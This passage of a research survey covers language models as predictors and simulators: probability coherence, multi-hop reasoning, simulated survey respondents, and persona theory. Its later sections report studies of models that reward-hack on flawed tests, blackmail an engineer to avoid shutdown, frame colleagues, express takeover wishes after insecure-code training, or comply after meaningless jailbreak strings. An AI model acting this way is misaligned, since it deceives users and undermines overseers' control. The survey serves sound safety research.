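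0.258 · 0.114 + 0.742 · 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked each model for these probabilities in separate conversations and compared its direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, it was equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

### Two known facts in one step

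A two-hop question, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", requires a model to find the director and then the director's birth year. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) built such questions from Wikidata and kept only those for which a model could answer each step separately. Without written reasoning, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 irrelevant chains of facts, all three answered 100% correctly. When they had to recall the facts for four or more hops from memory, none answered more than 12% correctly.

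Models have improved considerably at this. On a set of two-hop questions described in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, GPT-4 scored 9.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. Gemini got that score with filler, a count from 1 to 300 before the answer, and scored 46% without it. The counting contains no reasoning, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a further jump in 2026, from two or three hops for GPT-5.6 Sol to four or five for GPT-6 Astra. One question was which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described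 the Danube as the longest river flowing through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. The author wrote only 24 questions of various kinds, so the results are a rough guide.

One likely reason for the difficulty is the order of a network's layers. The network identifies the director of *Jaws* in some middle layer, but it may store his birth year in layers it has already passed. Earlier work summarized in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that networks often identify the intermediate answer but do not use it in later layers. The post about Astra suggests that the model improved because it runs through layers more than once, which gives it several chances to retrieve facts.

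As with reversed facts, models seem to learn to combine two facts mainly when doing so helps them predict their training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts. The models could combine two of them if they wrote out their reasoning, or if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but otherwise failed completely. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models failed to combine facts about a held-out group of people even when they answered both single questions correctly.

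### Why a perfect predictor might contradict itself

One explanation is that all these contradictions are prediction errors. A predictor that worked from one accurate model of the world would use the same fact however the question was worded, so rewording the question should not change its answer.

The other explanation is that the training text has many authors, who disagree and make mistakes. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. Two types each have consistent beliefs that conflict with the other's, and the third has no coherent viewpoint. A small network trained on 10,000 documents from this source reproduced the mixture, so its documents contradicted one another as the source's did. Of the documents it generated, 31% were consistent with the first type, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third.

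Disagreement among writers does not by itself produce answers of 70% for rain and 45% for no rain. Suppose half of all writers think rain is 80% likely and the other half 40%. Their average is 60% for rain and 40% for no rain, which is coherent, as an average of coherent forecasts always is. The averages become incoherent if different people tend to write about the two questions. If optimists about rain write three quarters of the passages about whether it will rain, the average there is 0.75 · 80 + 0.25 · 40 = 70%. If they write only three eighths of the passages about whether it will stay dry, the average there is 0.375 · 20 + 0.625 · 60 = 45%. Such a difference is plausible because people often phrase a question in terms of what they expect.

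People write both "80%" and "40%", so a perfect predictor would write each in some conversations instead of giving the average. Even two conversations with the same wording could therefore contradict each other.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that pretraining data are incoherent, so a model trained only to predict them is not irrational for being incoherent too. On this view, the rules of logic and probability apply to a model only after further training for truthfulness. By that standard, the bettor has found a mistake in an assistant, but not necessarily in a base model.

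### Telling the explanations apart

One way to test whether a model's contradictions come from imitating authors who disagree is to look for contradictions within a single speaker's voice. A writer who has just given rain a 70% chance seldom gives dry weather 45% in the next line, and a perfect predictor could infer from the earlier text which writer it was predicting. It would then contradict itself within one voice only as often as people do. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. This fits the disagreeing-authors explanation, but the model may have adjusted each number to fit the others.

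In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations with the same model can therefore settle on different views. Different imagined authors would produce this pattern, but so would a random slip early in the reasoning that the model then built on.

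If a model contradicts itself because it samples different authors, its answers should also vary when the same question is repeated. Yet in the stock test, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five attempts, even though the researchers sampled them at random. Its contradictions came from stable differences between its answers to different questions. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the disagreeing-authors explanation for that model, but weaker evidence about base models, because post-training may have made the answers less varied.

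Sensitivity to irrelevant wording is hard to interpret because a perfect predictor should react to some differences in style. A carefully worded question, for example, is more likely to come with a careful answer. A perfect predictor has much less reason to react to an unrelated remark. Andrews and Sarkar added notes to the prompt such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and most of them raised incoherence. The largest increases came from notes that expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling of 70%. Irrelevant numbers also sway people, so a perfect predictor would copy some of this effect. To measure how much, researchers would need to give people the same questions.

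In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths found that models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Potash's newer results are harder to explain as copying of those errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give a claim with several parts a higher probability than its other answers implied, as people often do, but Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to err in the opposite direction. If both models had inherited their bias from the same human writing, they should err in the same direction.

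Scale should also help to distinguish the explanations. If contradictions are prediction errors, they should keep shrinking as models improve. If they come from human writers, they should level off at the human rate. In the table, mixed results on mathematics fell sharply as Qwen3 grew, and those on facts fell less among the models that got any right. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 kinds of question about each case in medicine, a deduction game and social science, and tried to predict some answers from a single belief inferred from the others. This worked well for the most capable models and poorly for weak ones. Presenting the same decision as a bet or as a matter of costs often changed the answers of weak models but hardly affected the strongest. Errors are the simpler explanation for these trends, but no study here measured the human rate, so the trends do not show where the improvement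 would stop.

The strongest models have also had more elaborate post-training, which could explain part of the trend. Direct comparisons are few and old. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that instruction-tuned Mistral models were about as coherent as their pretrained versions. Larger Mistral models were somewhat more coherent, which suggests that size improves coherence on its own, at least in that small comparison.

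Written reasoning made Qwen3's answers more consistent across wordings but left many contradictions. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and a model's answers were no more coherent when it reasoned longer about the same question. Contradictions can remain because a model can reason to different conclusions in separate conversations.

For two-hop questions, though, writing out the steps largely solves the problem, and the disagreeing-authors explanation hardly applies. Authors may disagree about who directed a film, but few who know the director and the director's birth year would give a different year for "the director of *Jaws*". A model that can state both facts but gets the year wrong is making a prediction error, because it fails to combine them in the computation available before the next token. More pretraining does not quickly fix this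 in small models. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, read three people's birth years and a few statements that one person was born in the same year as another. When a question required one such link, the best models gave the right year about half the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time.

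## Simulated survey respondents and conversation partners

If a predictor contradicts itself because it imitates writers who disagree, sampling from it many times should reproduce the range of their views. Social scientists rely on a similar assumption when they put survey questions to a language model instead of to people, and so do developers who test chatbots on simulated users. Researchers can compare these simulations with real people's answers to test janus's claim that a good enough predictor simulates the people who write text.

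### A mixture of speakers

Jacob Andreas set out the idea behind such simulations in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Documents rarely describe their authors' beliefs and goals, but these shape what the authors write, so a model that predicts text well has to infer them from the text so far. The small network trained on the artificial encyclopedia did this, and could continue a text as an author with consistent beliefs would, although the network as a whole had no consistent beliefs. A linear probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activity at the fifth token of a new document. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for one type, 89% of the statements it generated fit that type.

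Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express this as a formula. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z everything about the speaker that affects it, such as beliefs, mood and goals. Then

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) · p(u | c, z)

where the sum runs over all possible speakers. Suppose half of them are comfortable with money and say their finances are fine 80% of the time, while the other half are struggling and say so 20% of the time. With no other information, the probability of "fine" is 50%. If the speaker has already mentioned losing a job, which struggling speakers do nine times as often, the weights become 10% and 90%, and the probability of "fine" falls to 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 26%.

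On this view, repeated samples from one prompt should produce different people in the right proportions, because a few facts can fit many people. Two conversations that begin with a 35-year-old nurse may produce one who loves the job and one who hates it, and Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error. To keep talking to the same nurse, a researcher has to leave all of the nurse's earlier answers in the context.

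### Answering as a person and estimating a population

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, August 2026) compared simulated answers with those of real Americans on 59 economic questions, each with four possible answers, from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. It tested three open base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions.

In one task, called emulation, the model answered as a single participant. The base models received an interview that stopped where the participant was about to speak, and the post-trained models were instructed to play a participant. Each model answered every question 100 times without seeing the options, and another language model sorted the answers into Pew's categories. The sorting agreed with a human annotator's in 74% of a sample, so it accounts for some of the measured error. In the other task, estimation, the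 model had to give the percentage of people who would choose each option. The researchers ran both tasks for the whole population and for six groups, including Democrats, very conservative people and Protestants.

They measured error in two ways. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated and real results to match. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far along the scale those answers would have to move. If a model puts 10% of the answers one option away from where they belong, both errors are 0.1. If it puts them at the opposite end of the four-option scale, the total variation distance is still 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.3. The table gives averages over the seven conditions, with total variation distance first and Wasserstein distance second.

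| Model | Error when answering as a person | Error when estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 / 0.457 | 0.236 / 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 / 0.703 | 0.213 / 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 / 0.415 | 0.278 / 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 / 0.573 | 0.285 / 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 / 0.443 | 0.223 / 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 / 0.643 | 0.185 / 0.347 |
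| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 / 0.267 |
| Uniform guess (25% for each option) | 0.271 / 0.582 | 0.271 / 0.582 |

When the models answered as a person, every base model beat its post-trained version, in every condition and on both measures. But the post-trained models were a weak baseline, and the base models' results against a uniform guess were mixed. On Wasserstein distance, they beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their wrong answers were usually close to the right ones. On total variation distance, they beat it in only 11, winning all six comparisons for Democrats and very liberal people and losing all six for Republicans and very conservative people. This is mainly because the liberal groups' real answers were further from an even split, which made the uniform guess easier to beat.

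The researchers also measured how much the six groups' answers differed from one another. Base models typically shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. The 70% is probably too high, because each simulated group gave only about 80 usable answers per question, and two samples of that size differ somewhat by chance even if they come from the same source. Base models were also better than post-trained models at reproducing which groups were most alike.

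Post-trained models were better at estimating percentages in two of the three pairs and about equal in the third. The post-trained Olmo 3.1 32B had an error of 0.185 when it estimated the percentages and 0.427 when it answered as a person. It evidently had information about American opinion that its simulated answers did not reflect.

### The next message in a conversation

In September 2026, Kang and colleagues tested seven pairs of open models, with up to 24 billion parameters, by having them write the human user's next message in English conversations. The conversations came from five collections. One consists of Reddit threads, two of people's chats with AI assistants, and two of conversations in which one person helps another plan a trip or make bookings.

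A perfect predictor would have the same average loss on people's messages as on its own. These are the losses of two of the pairs on Reddit, in nats per token.

| Model | Loss on people's messages | Loss on its own messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 2.60 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 2.59 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 4.45 | 1.19 |

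The post-trained Qwen3 predicted its own messages very well and people's messages very poorly. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity between the two, which is accurate for some collections but overstated for others. On the trip-planning conversations, the Mistral base model's losses were 2.39 on people's messages and 2.49 on its own, but on one collection of AI chats they were 1.28 and 2.19. The base models usually predicted people's messages better than their own, much as Cao and colleagues found in longer texts. All five collections are public, so the models may have trained on some of the human messages, which would lower their loss on those messages.

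The post-trained Mistral predicts people's messages worse than its base version does. It looks better when judged only by the gap between its two losses, which is 0.25 nats compared with 0.47 for the base version, but that gap is a less direct measure.

Base and post-trained models differed clearly in the trip-planning conversations, in which the user has a private list of wishes. When the assistant opened one conversation by asking how the user was, both the real person and a base model said they were well and thanked it. A post-trained model immediately asked for outdoor seating and places that were careful about COVID. Post-trained models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

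Kang and colleagues warn that base models sometimes produce replies that don't belong in the conversation, and that over a long conversation they lose track of what the speaker wants. The experiments do not show how quickly this happens, because they score single messages within existing conversations. To address these problems, the researchers had a base model write several candidate messages and a post-trained model choose one without changing it. In the booking conversations, this combination reproduced people's sequences of moves, such as asking, informing and thanking, better than either kind of model alone, but it lost some of the base model's variety.

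### What post-training changes

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested for the loss of variety with a task that involved no opinions. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability, and it answered A all 200 times. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right percentages.

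They then followed the open model OLMo 2 through its training, using five target distributions like this one. The average total variation distance from the targets rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Extra training does not in itself increase the distance, because a version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining, mainly on code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203. The version trained to follow instructions scored 0.540.

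The same failure distorts simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it Pew questions 50 times per description. In 57% of cases it gave the same answer every time. When they pooled the answers of 100 simulated people, the error was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) also describes models whose probabilities for the answer options are concentrated on one or two of them, unlike the percentages they state.

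Post-training does more than reduce the variety of models' answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured models' loss on those responses. Base models had lower loss than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The post-trained models' most likely answer also matched people's less often, which would not have happened if post-training had only made the models more certain. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in experiments on language processing and reasoning. One plausible reason is that post-training rewards correct answers, which makes models worse at predicting people's typical mistakes.

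The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the family's base models improved with each generation. This is some of the best evidence that models that predict text better also predict people better.

Further training can also make a model more like people when that is the goal. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, predicted responses in new experiments better than it had before the fine-tuning, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained models to match the distribution of people's survey answers, and the improvement carried over to new questions on the same subject. Some of the models got worse at unrelated tasks, such as creative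 ones.

### Too little context to identify a person

Even a perfect predictor can fail to simulate a particular person. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a description support some policy. Given only the description, a perfect predictor would express support in 60% of its samples. A sample would match the view of a randomly chosen person who fits the description only 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 52% of the time, but many samples together would come close to the 60/40 split. Missing context can therefore explain errors about individuals, but not errors in the proportions for a group.

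This distinction helps in interpreting a July 2026 experiment on how people change their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK how much they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their agreement again. Six post-trained language models each simulated every participant, using the same comments and a profile of the participant's demographics and personality.

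When the models also received the participant's real first rating, five of the six showed no overall tendency to predict second ratings that were too high or too low. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to invent the first rating from the profile, all six got the distributions of both ratings wrong. Leaving the demographic and personality details out of the profile made no consistent difference.

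Some of this comes from missing context, since a person's age and personality say little about their opinion of penalty shootouts. But a perfect predictor of these participants would have matched the proportion who gave each rating, even without knowing anyone's first rating, and the models gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. Even when given people's real first ratings, the models changed them more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to people's. Post-training might have caused these errors, but Pohl and colleagues found no general trend across versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of post-training, so the cause remains unclear.

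Binz and colleagues also found that personal details such as age, nationality and education hardly helped to predict individuals' responses. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations and was equally small for base models. One reason may be that a transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses, which predict the next one better.

Giving a model more relevant information about a person should improve its simulation of them. Park and Bernstein (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and gave the transcripts to the models that simulated them. The participants answered the same surveys again two weeks later, because people's answers can change, and no simulation can be expected to match a person's answers better than that person does.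 *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) makes the general point that no set of inputs captures a person completely.

Low average error is weak evidence that a simulation has captured an individual, because a model that gives everyone the average personality score will be close for most people and badly wrong for unusual ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models did roughly this when they answered personality questionnaires as specific people, although GPT-4 did better in some cases.

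### Errors that remain in base models

Post-training cannot have caused the base models' errors in the Pew study. Missing context about individuals does not explain them either, because the errors concern whole groups. Some are probably ordinary prediction errors. A model that underuses a participant's statement "I am a Democrat" will make the groups too similar, as these models did. The base models that Jang and colleagues tested also missed both of the more complicated target distributions, which had five options each.

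Part of the error might remain even for a perfect predictor. Pew surveyed a sample of American adults, while a perfect predictor of interview transcripts would answer like the people who appear in them, who may differ from the population. Kang and colleagues note that nobody has established which groups are over- or under-represented among the speakers a base model imitates. The dates differ too, since Pew asked its questions in 2019 and the models' training text runs into 2024 or 2025.

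Models also know more than most of the people they imitate. According to Kang and colleagues, base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. A perfect predictor would match the human rate.

Knowledge may also interfere when post-trained models play the users of a chatbot. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which an AI assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied objected to 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, objected to 27.1% of each. Whether Luna objected depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that another model judged to be false, Luna objected 58% of the time, often arguing against the belief it was supposed to hold, while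 real users objected 12% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol and two Claude models responded to disagreement more as people do, but they objected far more often overall than real users did. Huang did not measure what the models or users knew or test base models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of post-training.

### What frontier base models might show

Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat these comparisons on their unreleased base models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error when it estimated Pew's percentages, but this does not show how well its base model would answer as a person. A much better base model might reproduce the full differences between groups, or the differences might stay too small because the training text represents some groups poorly. Grief-Albert and colleagues say it is unknown whether the trade-off between the two tasks persists in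 frontier models.

The largest base models in these studies have about 70 billion parameters. None of the studies tested the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which is much more recent than most of the models they used. Testing it on the Pew questions would show whether the errors shrink as prediction improves. Separating the effect of scale from that of the training data, though, would require several models of different sizes trained on the same text.

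## AI assistants as characters learned from text

Post-trained models simulate survey respondents and chatbot users worse than their base versions do, partly because they answer in much the same voice whoever they are supposed to be. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one theory of where that voice comes from. It extends janus's simulator idea to AI assistants, describing an assistant as a character that a predictor plays. All three authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the idea to earlier writers, including janus and Andreas.

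### The persona selection model

According to the theory, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, such as real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. People who use a chatbot are mostly talking to this character, so its traits largely explain what the chatbot does.

In janus's terms, the network is the simulator and the Assistant is a simulacrum. On this theory, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants or believes, even if the same question about the network has no clear meaning.

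The theory also predicts that each post-training example, a prompt paired with an answer, will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Suppose a pretrained model gives a 90% chance that the Assistant is competent and honest, 9% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. In a training example, the Assistant slips a security hole into a program that a user asked for. If the three characters would do this 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice from 1% to 48%. A second such example raises it to 92%.

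### How narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a milder example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it had in the late 19th century.

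The theory suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, both honest and malicious characters would write it, so the example is hardly evidence of malice. Models trained on the same code with such requests added did not become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. They gave Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was rewarded and honest solutions failed. Models that learned to cheat also did worse on tests of other misconduct, including blackmail and framing a colleague for a crime. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny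 mention that such prompts had no measurable benefit in another team's replication, so the remedy may depend on the model.

Good conduct learned in some areas seems to extend to others too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas that the training did not cover.

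These results fit the theory well, but the theory might have fitted the opposite results too. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers. If careless characters in the example were as likely to write it as malicious ones, carelessness would remain nine times as likely as malice after any number of training examples, and the theory would predict no spread of malice. The theory does not specify how often each kind of character writes insecure code, so it is easier to apply after an experiment than before one. This objection is weaker for the bird names, since few modern writers use 19th-century names. Researchers could test the theory more strictly by measuring such frequencies in the pretraining text and using them to predict which traits will spread.

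### Traces of the character

Assistants also behave in ways that developers had no obvious reason to teach them in post-training. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, stopping just before the name of a secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. This is good evidence that models fill in the Assistant's character from pretraining text, but weak evidence that the model has such a goal, because the researchers had already written that there was one.

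Other evidence comes from features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature that became more active after the model was trained on a narrow kind of misconduct. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how much the model misbehaved. In pretraining documents, it is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. A separate study found a direction in models' activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The direction already existed in the base versions of the models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

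Marks and colleagues note that this evidence may be biased, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find them more often. One comparison did find features specific to the post-trained model, though they were under 1% of the total.

Some of the models' behavior is unlike that of any human character. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and certain meaningless strings of text make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limits, much as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will have a scientist in the novel say so. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any strange behavior could count as a failed attempt to play the character.

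### Goals outside the character

Marks and colleagues do not know whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. If they did, developers could make an assistant safe by giving the character good intentions. In one extreme view, the network only runs the simulation and has no more goals than the laws of physics do. In the opposite view, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them.

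An intermediate possibility is that the network might learn a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If post-training rewards it for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Games. Bob doesn't know the answer, so neither character lies, but the system as a whole deceives the user.

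One experiment suggests that a post-trained model is no longer purely a predictor. Researchers wrote a user message promising a probability question about dice if a coin landed heads and a request for a program to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The text stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it generally favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

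These words are the user's, so the Assistant's preferences affected text outside its own lines. The network may have acquired the preferences itself, it may predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or post-training may have strengthened the Assistant's traits in every character the network plays. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Another reason to doubt the theory is that much heavier reinforcement learning could give language models goals that belong to no persona. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate, so their pursuit of a win cannot come from a character in a text. Marks and colleagues expect heavier reinforcement learning to at least create more opportunities for such goals to arise. The theory did not seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew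 substantially, but they did not measure this.

### Predicting what a misaligned AI would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) supposes that a powerful language model is a predictive model of the world. The paper uses the word "camera" for the whole process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training data. On this view, a prompt is evidence that the camera has recorded certain words. The model infers which situations would most likely have produced those words and predicts what comes next.

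A predictor could be very useful. A user could give it the start of a researcher's project and ask for the report from a year later, and to predict the report well it would have to work out what the researcher did in between. But it would also have to infer who wrote the report. As AI systems write more of the world's text, the most likely author may be an AI, possibly one that wants to mislead its readers. In that case the predictor would write what that AI would write, even though it had no bad goals itself, and the user might not notice.

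Asking for more impressive work makes this more likely. Suppose that humans write 95% of the reports on an unsolved problem and AIs write 5%, and that one human report in 10,000 solves the problem, compared with one AI report in 100. Given that a report solves it, the probability that an AI wrote it is

0.05 · 0.01 / (0.05 · 0.01 + 0.95 · 0.0001) ≈ 0.84

If a tenth of those AIs were misaligned, about 8% of the solutions would come from a misaligned author.

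As their main remedy, Hubinger and colleagues propose choosing the prompt, or any fine-tuning that serves the same purpose, so that the most likely author of the text that follows is a trustworthy human. This is difficult because a user can give the model only observations. Stating that a text comes from a certain newspaper is weaker evidence than including the newspaper's web address, and even an address can be fake. When a model reasons in several steps, the user has to ensure that it is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at every step. The approach aims only at human-level and slightly superhuman work. Hubinger and colleagues still considered it the safest known way to get such work from a language model, partly because prediction is a simple objective, which they thought made it easier to instill than others.

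They also acknowledged that a model trained only on past text might not generalize to future dates. A document from 2040 never occurs in today's training data, so even a perfect predictor could continue it in any way. In practice, a model would probably rely on what people have written about the future, including stories about AI.

### Changing what the training text describes

After post-training, the model no longer has to infer whether an AI is speaking, because the Assistant is one. Its behavior then depends on how it predicts an AI would act, and much of the text it learned from describes AIs as dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy and suggests filtering out "AI doom" text, though this might reduce the model's abilities. A 2025 experiment, summarized in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), gave early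 support to this concern. Models exploited flaws in their rewards more after training on documents in which language models do so, and less after training on documents that claimed the opposite.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea from the start of pretraining. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

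| Training text | Scenarios on which the added documents were modeled | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents about aligned AIs had a large effect, including on scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that ordinary text makes models misaligned is weaker. Each scenario offered two options, presented in both orders, so a model with no preference would score 50%. In the first set of scenarios, both the models trained on ordinary text and those trained on stories of misaligned AIs scored close to 50%, which means they were choosing almost at random. But removing most text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices, which suggests that this text has some influence.

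The difference persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one also trained on documents about aligned AIs did so 9% of the time. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The added documents lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

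### Larger models and longer post-training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers added 340 million tokens of these documents after pretraining, followed by reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In conversations, documents about misaligned AIs usually helped as much as documents about aligned ones. When the models acted as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks, the documents made no significant difference on average.

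Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) combined texts about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude with stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, the combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the texts about Claude's principles also lasted through reinforcement learning, while the effect in OpenAI's experiment mostly faded. This may be because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior.

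Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This fits the persona theory, since post-training shaped Claude's character in particular, and an AI with another name would be closer to the AIs in the pretraining text.

Researchers disagree about how early the documents have to appear. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' models made misaligned choices at similar rates whether the documents were added throughout pretraining (13.2%) or only in its last 1% (15.2%). In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead inserted short first-person reflections on an assistant's values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. On moral dilemmas that the training did not target, reflections throughout pretraining led to safer choices than reflections only at the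 end. The advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. Late reflections were enough for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

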